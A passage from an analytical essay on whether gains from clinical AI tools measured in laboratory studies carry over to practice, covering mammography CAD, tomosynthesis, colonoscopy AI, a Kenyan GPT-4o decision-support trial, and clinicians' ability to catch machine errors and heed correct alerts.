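The benefit most likely disappeared because CAD produced far more false marks in routine screening. In the laboratory test, it made 340 marks and picked out 16 of the 31 cancers, or roughly 20 false marks for each cancer marked. Fenton's team put the figure in screening at nearly 2,000. A radiologist can sensibly take every mark seriously in the laboratory, but if she did so in screening she would recall far too many patients. She therefore learns to dismiss marks, and some of those she dismisses will be on cancers.

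Radiologists may also give too much weight to the absence of a CAD mark. In a reader study cited in the 2015 paper, they were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had not marked it. Inexperience with the software is a weaker explanation, because excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the 2015 results.

The rise in false alarms also shrank, either with time or with a wider selection of facilities. In a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% after centres adopted computer-aided detection, and sensitivity did not change.

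Some of the practice evidence favoured CAD. AuntMinnie reports that Gromet's 2008 comparison found higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. A randomised trial from the same year, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. However, that trial tested CAD as a replacement for the second reader, which is a different question from the one in the American studies. CAD could save a radiologist's time in a programme that uses two readers even if it did nothing for a clinic that had only ever used one.

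One later laboratory study of CAD did match the results seen in practice. This reader study used mammograms from DMIST, the large trial described in the first section, and found that the software had no effect, helpful or harmful, on radiologists' interpretations. By then most American radiologists were already using CAD.

### Tomosynthesis

Breast tomosynthesis did much better. On an ordinary mammogram, overlapping tissue can hide a tumour or resemble one. In tomosynthesis, the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into thin slices, which the radiologist can view one at a time.

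*Assessing Radiologist Performance Using Combined Digital Mammography and Breast Tomosynthesis* (Rafferty and colleagues, 2013) reported two reader studies with a total of 27 radiologists. Adding tomosynthesis raised the average AUC by about 0.07 in each study, and the readers recalled fewer women without cancer. Friedewald and colleagues (2014) then compared results before and after 13 US centres introduced tomosynthesis. Recalls fell from 107 to 91 per 1,000 examinations and cancers found rose from 4.2 to 5.4 per 1,000, both in the direction expected from the reader studies.

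The size of each change depended on where it was measured. A 2024 review, *Diagnostic performance of tomosynthesis plus synthetic mammography versus full‐field digital mammography*, lists results for a newer version in which the computer also builds the flat image from the slices. Three of its studies also give figures for ordinary digital mammography:

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, ordinary → tomosynthesis | False alarms, ordinary → tomosynthesis |
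|---|---|---|
| Bernardi (Italy) | 6.3 → 8.8 | 3.4% → 4.5% |
| Aujero (US) | 5.3 → 6.1 | 8.2% → 3.7% |
| Freer (US) | 5.9 → 5.9 | 8.1% → 5.2% |

The American radiologists had been recalling about 8% of healthy women and cut that rate sharply. The Italians had been recalling 3.4%, so they had few false alarms to eliminate. They found more cancers instead, with slightly more false alarms. A clearer image makes it easier for radiologists to tell cancer from healthy tissue, but each programme's recall threshold determines whether this leads to fewer false alarms or more cancers found. A reader study can show that improvement is possible without showing which of the two a particular programme will get.

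I think the difference between CAD and tomosynthesis has a lot to do with how each one helps.

Tomosynthesis removes overlapping tissue from every woman's images, whether or not the radiologist expects cancer. CAD only adds suggestions to the existing image, so its benefit depends on how the radiologist responds to them, and that response changes when nearly all the suggestions are wrong. Better imaging doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In Gallas and colleagues' laboratory study, digital mammography's advantage over film disappeared, possibly because of how the images were processed.

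### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

AI for colonoscopy is a useful test case because its trials involved real patients. The software analyzes the video from the bowel and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer.

Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with about 18,000 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 44% of colonoscopies with AI and 36% without it, but they did not find more of the advanced growths that matter most. Results from routine use have been less consistent. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found that detection did not improve after a US centre simply switched the software on.

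A gap measured in a trial can be smaller in ordinary care, even when both involve real patients. Doctors in a trial know that someone is counting the polyps they find with and without the box on the screen, and they may look harder when the box is there. A doctor with a full list of patients in ordinary care has less reason to look harder.

Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, comparing assisted with unassisted examinations would become misleading after the software arrived. The tool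 would appear to help more and more, partly because doctors were getting worse without it, an effect that short trials can't detect.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence for current screening software is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

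In an earlier laboratory study of the same product, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) had 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without AI. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with AI, and false alarms did not increase. The gain in percentage points was therefore more than twice as large in practice as in the laboratory. The relative reductions in missed cancers were closer, at 18% in the laboratory and 26% in the trial.

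Some of that agreement must be luck, because the reader study compared each radiologist with herself while the trial compared two ways of organising a whole programme. The trial's sensitivity also needs careful reading. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
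| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number appearing between screenings should have fallen by about 76.

Most of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to some women being treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. Either way, detecting them raises the measured sensitivity. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the extra cancers detected rather than from the fall in interval cancers.

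This is still a much better record than CAD's. A programme that adopted the Swedish arrangement would probably find more cancers with less work for its radiologists, whose reading fell by 44% in the trial's interim results. It is not yet clear how much illness the arrangement would prevent.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Few studies have tested language models in live patient care. Two of the largest took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, and their results seem at first to conflict.

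Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. When the officer finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but does not have to act on.

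Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had split the officers at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below for the main study period are worked out from the published reductions:

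| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the AI tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. Officers left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing anyone the alerts. Penda's managers then coached the officers, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

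Penda also had to fix problems that no vignette study would have exposed, while the model's medical knowledge stayed the same. Early versions gave advice after the officer had already explained the plan to the patient, when changing the plan was awkward. Responses also slowed badly once dozens of officers were using the tool at once, and engineers had to rework it.

Korom and colleagues also checked whether the final colour matched the physicians' opinion of the visit:

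| Visits with an error | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Visits marked with a worse colour had more errors, except in the choice of tests. Even among visits marked green, the physicians judged the diagnosis wrong or incomplete in about one in five, so a clinic that stopped checking those visits would miss these errors.

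That standard was unreliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it can't explain the reductions. A more serious worry is that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so a visit could look better on paper even if the care was the same. Ratings of history-taking, which depend heavily on what the officer writes down, improved the most. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

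### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in the same network four days after the first study's data ended. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against Emanuel. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They telephoned the patients after three and 14 days to check for treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

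Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

The paper does not explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions. A possible reason is that the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups ended up spread very unevenly over the 16 clinics. According to the paper's table of patients, 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

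Suppose, purely for illustration, that failure is common at Zimmerman and rare at Pipeline, and that AI cuts it by a fifth at both:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3.2% of 1,088 | 4.0% of 401 |
| Pipeline | 0.8% of 90 | 1.0% of 585 |
| Both clinics together | 3.0% | 2.2% |

AI helps at each clinic but appears to do harm overall, because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic with more failures. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, which removes this kind of distortion. This makes the adjusted figure better to use than the raw totals. The adjusted figure is still uncertain, and the raw totals show how few failures it rests on.

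The trial did repeat the first study's finding about notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. But specific actions did not clearly improve. Among patients with fever, 42% received appropriate antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. These results suggest that the notes may have improved more than the care, though some of the groups were small.

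### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer failures

Even if the tool prevented as many treatment errors as in the first study, the trial would probably have missed the benefit, because most coughs and fevers get better whatever the officer prescribes. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in 57% of visits without AI. In the trial, treatment failed in only 2% of visits. If the error rate was similar in both, at least 96% of treatment errors did not lead to a failure within two weeks.

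If every failure came from a treatment error, and AI cut errors and failures by the same 13%, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. By the same method, a trial would need nearly 140,000 patients to detect the smaller fall. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gives almost the same number, 139,000, in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

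Two weeks is also too short to detect some of the most important benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, the visit might well have counted as a success in the trial. A two-week follow-up would also miss undiagnosed high blood pressure.

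A panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas the first study's best results came while managers were coaching officers to use it. Some officers in the comparison group had presumably used AI Consult during the first study and may have kept habits they learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

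Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes. He's right about the arithmetic, but someone could use the same argument to defend a tool that improved only the notes. The two Penda studies aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. They do show that a vendor shouldn't present "13% fewer treatment errors" as 13% fewer patients harmed.

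### What the tool is compared with

The gap between people with and without a tool also depends on what those without it are allowed to do. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, 2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial by Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic language model with European certification, which was reported in September 2026 to have saved doctors time without making them more accurate.

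In ALLIANCE, a laboratory study, 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, worked through three written cases of rare diseases. Those with the software took 94 seconds per case and put the right diagnosis first 33% of the time, compared with 206 seconds and 35% for those using their usual sources.

The first group was right 22% of the time before consulting the software. In a simple before-and-after study, Prof. Valmed would have appeared to raise that figure by 11 points. But the comparison group did as well by looking things up, as doctors would at work. Many vignette studies forbid this, so they may find a benefit that would not appear in ordinary care.

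An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, had the opposite result. Students using a language model were more accurate but took longer. If the gap can reverse between two laboratory studies in one specialty, a hospital should be wary of expecting the same gap among different staff using a different tool.

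Time saved in studies may not carry over to everyday care either. A physician working from a written case only has to find the diagnosis, whereas in a clinic she also has to examine the patient and explain the plan. At Penda, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI.

### When a measured gap survives

Improvements found in laboratory studies are most likely to appear in everyday care when the technology gives clinicians better information, as tomosynthesis does. They are least likely to appear when the benefit depends on how clinicians respond to advice, because their responses change with the number of false alerts, the pressure of work and whether anyone is watching. Computer-aided detection (CAD) failed for this reason, and AI Consult did little until managers persuaded clinical officers to use it.

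For an improvement to appear in everyday care, clinicians in the study also need the same alternatives as clinicians at work, such as a second reader in a European screening programme or a search engine in a hospital office. Clinicians at work need room to improve too, because a tool that mainly prevents false alarms will do little for a programme that has hardly any.

An improvement found in a study is more likely to persist in everyday care on the measure the researchers used than on later outcomes. Finding more adenomas does not necessarily reduce bowel cancer, nor do better notes necessarily make patients healthier. Researchers have to measure those outcomes directly, usually in far more people.

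These findings are a problem for both sides of the argument about mandatory review. That argument depends on the difference in performance between a machine alone and a machine with a clinician checking it. The difference comes entirely from how the clinician responds to the machine, and laboratory studies have predicted effects of this kind least reliably.

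## Whether clinicians correct a machine's errors and heed its warnings

As given in an earlier section, the error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the reviewer's catch rate and w is the reviewer's wrongful override rate. Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

The table shows a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors. The last column gives the highest rate at which she could wrongly override the machine and still do more good than harm.

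| Machine's error rate | Wrongful override rate | Error rate after review | Break-even override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.25% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 3.45% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 12.5% |

In the top row, the clinician overrules the machine in only 1 of every 20 cases it gets right, but she still raises the error rate by nearly half.

The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the reviewer looks at all of them, and that when she rejects a wrong output she replaces it with a right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may settle on an equally wrong diagnosis of heart failure. The formula also holds c and w constant, although a loss of vigilance could lower both as the machine improves.

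Errors also differ in the harm they do. Review is worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, when:

e × c × (average harm of the errors she corrects) > (1 − e) × w × (average harm of the errors she introduces)

In the top row, she corrects 25 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces 47.5. A hospital should still want her if the errors she corrects are on average more than 1.9 times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

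### What a contest between doctor and machine leaves out

The formula doesn't include the clinician's unaided error rate. Suppose a machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and two radiologists, working alone, are each wrong in 100. The first makes the same 50 mistakes as the machine, plus 50 others. The second makes all her mistakes on cases that the machine gets right. Each overrules the machine only when she feels sure, and in doing so changes five of its right answers to wrong ones. The first catches none of the machine's errors, so 55 errors remain. The second might catch 40, leaving 15. A study comparing each radiologist, working alone, with the machine would find the same result for both, a 10% error rate against the machine's 5%.

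A study of clinicians working unaided can establish their error rate after reviewing a machine's answers only if they ignore the machine and always substitute their own answer. In that case, the two error rates are the same.

Shared mistakes also complicate measurement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of experiments on how people use AI advice, counts over-reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This is a sensible way to study persuasion, but it excludes cases in which the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, and a patient is no better off when the mistake was independent. Clinicians could therefore show little over-reliance by this measure and still have a low catch rate.

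### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

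Their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong is a catch rate, and their errors when it was right are wrongful overrides. Putting both into the formula, with e at 12 in 40, or 30%, gives the last column:

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
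| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, and the difference was slight. Much of the lost accuracy came from readers wrongly overriding suggestions, which happened at a rate of 18% to 20%. That figure probably overstates the harm, because a reader who chose a neighbouring category was counted as wrong even when the woman's care would have been the same.

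In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a deliberately biased AI model cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model's output came with explanations, which might be expected to help clinicians spot its mistakes, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, worked through six vignettes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three vignettes. The newsletter AI-Rx gives mean scores of 73.3% for this group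 and 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, gives 76% and 90% for the version published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

Both pairs of averages understate the errors' effect, because half of the cases contained no errors. If the whole 14-point gap in the published version came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The comparison group received only correct AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians given the faulty suggestions did worse than they would have without AI.

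Spotting a false statement in fluent text may be harder than rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the fabricated statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no more likely to notice an error when it mattered more to the patient.

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. In a small study for *CARE* (2026), a tool that checks AI-written medical summaries, three clinicians compared 75 summaries with the original records and found 50.4% of the true omissions. When the tool also flagged possible gaps, the clinicians and the tool together found 79%. The three clinicians co-wrote the paper and presumably looked harder than most doctors would at the end of a shift.

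### Doctors who don't budge

Dratsch's more experienced readers were less swayed by bad advice, but experience can also make clinicians less responsive to good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI correctly identified every case of severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Cardiologists working without the AI misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. Their reporting stayed much the same when they had its help, and the most experienced were the least influenced.

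A hospital therefore can't improve review just by telling its doctors to be more sceptical. A doctor who gives less weight to everything the machine produces will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers. If the machine is accurate, the wrong rejections soon outweigh the extra errors caught. Review improves only if the doctor can tell the machine's errors from its right answers.

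Clinicians can also show some automation bias and still benefit greatly from an AI overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians graded deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. In 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without the AI and wrong with it, mostly in borderline cases. But they made their most common error 88 times without the AI and only 21 times with it.

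### A machine that got steadily worse

In most of these experiments, the machine's error rate stayed constant. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice when an AI's accuracy fell. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

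Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, since there were only two possible answers.

The first block is worse news for mandatory review, because there the machine worked well. It was wrong once in ten recordings, and the participants using it were wrong nearly twice in ten. The formula puts limits on their wrongful override rate:

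0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × w = 0.186

w was about 21% if they caught every error and still about 9.5% if they caught none. With a catch rate of 58%, they would have needed a w below 6.4% to break even.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and people often propose it as a remedy for automation bias. It didn't help, and in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for the participants who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that forcing does harm and better evidence that forcing doesn't cure automation bias.

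The forced group's first answers, given before any advice, stayed about equally accurate in all four blocks. The recordings therefore hadn't become harder, and the errors came from participants giving up right answers after the machine's advice contradicted them. Their confidence in their first answers still fell as the experiment went on. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

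Many of the participants had less experience than the physicians a hospital would put in charge of such a tool. Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, though experience made no difference to the results. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, and they can't say how much this mismatch contributed. A cardiologist at work would have the patient in the room, and could listen again or order an ultrasound scan.

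### Overridden drug alerts

For decades, hospitals have used prescribing software that alerts doctors when a drug might interact with another, cause an allergic reaction or duplicate something the patient already takes. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to override an alert, so those figures don't prove that doctors ignore computers, though they are often quoted as proof. For example, a doctor is right to dismiss an interaction warning that appears every time she renews a prescription the patient has tolerated for years. In 2014 Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts shown to prescribers in American outpatient care. The prescribers overrode 53%, and expert reviewers judged 53% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged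 from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. In a later study of hospital inpatients, the same group found that doctors overrode 73% of the common types of alert, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

An override rate alone is almost useless for judging accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. With that same override rate, people are right in every case if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but in only a third of cases if they override only right ones.

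Even the experts' verdicts on the overrides don't give a catch rate, because nobody judged the alerts that doctors accepted. Out of 1,000 alerts in the outpatient study, about 526 were overridden, 279 of them appropriately and 247 not. What follows depends on the other 474:

| If the accepted alerts were | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 34% |
| Half right, half wrong | 54% | 51% |

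Prescribers tell good warnings from bad ones fairly well in the top row, but no better than chance in the bottom row.

Inappropriate overrides seem to matter. In 2018 Wong and colleagues studied overridden alerts in intensive care and found that 82% of the overrides were appropriate. They also found about six times as many actual or potential drug injuries after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. Hospitals therefore have good reason to worry about doctors dismissing correct warnings, but the remedy may be to switch off the useless alerts. Officers in the Kenyan clinics also often did not follow sound advice.

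### German radiologists and the safety net

PRAIM, the German screening study mentioned earlier, provides the largest record of what radiologists do with an AI's warnings. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

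Radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer made by Vara, whose staff co-wrote the study. Vara's AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the worklist. For the most suspicious ones, a feature called the safety net showed an alert only if the radiologist had called the exam unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious spot, and she had to accept or reject it. Showing the warning only after she has formed her own opinion should limit automation bias, at least for false alarms.

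After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with the viewer, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, the early form that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

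The adjustment was needed because the women were not randomly assigned to groups. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancer in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to account for this, and the result held under several alternative methods. The Swedish trial, which used different software, avoided this problem by randomising and found a result in the same direction.

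The record of the alerts is more unusual than the detection rates:

| In the AI group (260,739 women) | Exams |
|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had called the exam unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

More than a third of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all the women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The second reader might have found some of them, so 204 is best taken as an upper limit. It still fits reasonably well with the extra cancer per 1,000 women.

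Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. Whether they were right to do so was unknown when the study came out, because a woman whose alert was rejected usually went home without further tests. The answer depends on how many of these women turned out to have a cancer that the alert had correctly marked:

| Rejected alerts that marked a real cancer | Cancers dismissed | Share of right warnings heeded |
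|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 23 | 90% |
| 5% | 58 | 78% |
| 19%, as among accepted alerts | 219 | 48% |

The bottom row would mean that radiologists could not tell good warnings from bad, which is unlikely. The consensus conferences also turned down about half of the accepted alerts, and some of the women concerned could have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up. That would still leave some doubt, because a slow-growing tumour might not become apparent by then.

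### Exams the machine called normal

PRAIM also shows what happened when radiologists checked exams that the AI had classified as normal. This bears most directly on mandatory review, because the obvious way to relax that rule in screening is to stop having radiologists read these exams. The next table gives the unadjusted figures for all of them, whether or not the radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag.

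| | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Exams the AI judged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 of these exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In the AI group, radiologists overruled the machine's all-clear and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. The other 1,885 recalls were needless. That is 94 for each cancer, compared with about six across the whole AI group. Radiologists wrongly overrode the machine on only 1.2% of the exams it cleared, a far lower rate than in any of the experiments above. Their errors still far outnumbered their corrections because the machine's all-clear was so rarely wrong.

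Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read these exams. The detection rate would have been 16.7% above the comparison group's instead of 17.6%, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall should still want the exams read, and many people might think that. The 20 cancers also include only those that radiologists found. Any that both the machine and the radiologists missed would appear later, but reading the exams did not help those women.

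The lower detection rate in the left-hand column might reflect automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an exam tagged as normal and 30 seconds on an untagged one without an alert. If cancers were equally common in both groups, radiologists who could see the tag found only about 55% as many as those who could not. But they also recalled slightly more women, which would be surprising if the tag had made them complacent. The counts are small and the groups were not random, so chance or a difference between the women could explain the gap.

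These figures describe software that was working properly. A reviewer is also meant to be a safeguard when the software stops working properly, for example after a change of scanner or a bad update. PRAIM provides little evidence about that. Schlicker and colleagues' participants mostly failed to notice such a change, and a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on an exam may not do better. Vara relies on automatic monitoring of each site instead.

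Other programmes have used AI to add a further human review. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a service in which two people read each mammogram as usual and the AI then flagged some for a further human decision. This found an extra 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists seem to gain much more from heeding an AI's warnings than from correcting its all-clears.

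### What doctors change in AI-written notes

Doctors now also review text drafted by a language model. Hospitals can easily count the edits, but the count is a poor measure of how many errors doctors catch. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians deleted about 216,000 sentences from 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes and inserted about 166,000 new ones. The average of more than three deletions per section shows that they were not signing the drafts unread, but a doctor can rewrite a paragraph for style and still leave a wrong dose in it.

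Finding what reviewers miss requires comparing the draft, the final version and the patient's record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, posted October 2026) reports a trial that did this in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

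| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviations expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 | 27% |

With 22 errors of each type, the plausible ranges are about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. A doctor who has just seen the child will be surprised to read about a symptom nobody mentioned, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical language. If "MS" in a note meant mitral stenosis and the draft has "multiple sclerosis", the sentence still reads smoothly, and she no longer sees the letters that might have made her question it.

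Clinicians changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions uncorrected, which a count of edits would have concealed. None of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records was seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but serious errors could occur in as many as one case in 20 and still plausibly be absent from a sample of 58 AI-drafted cases.

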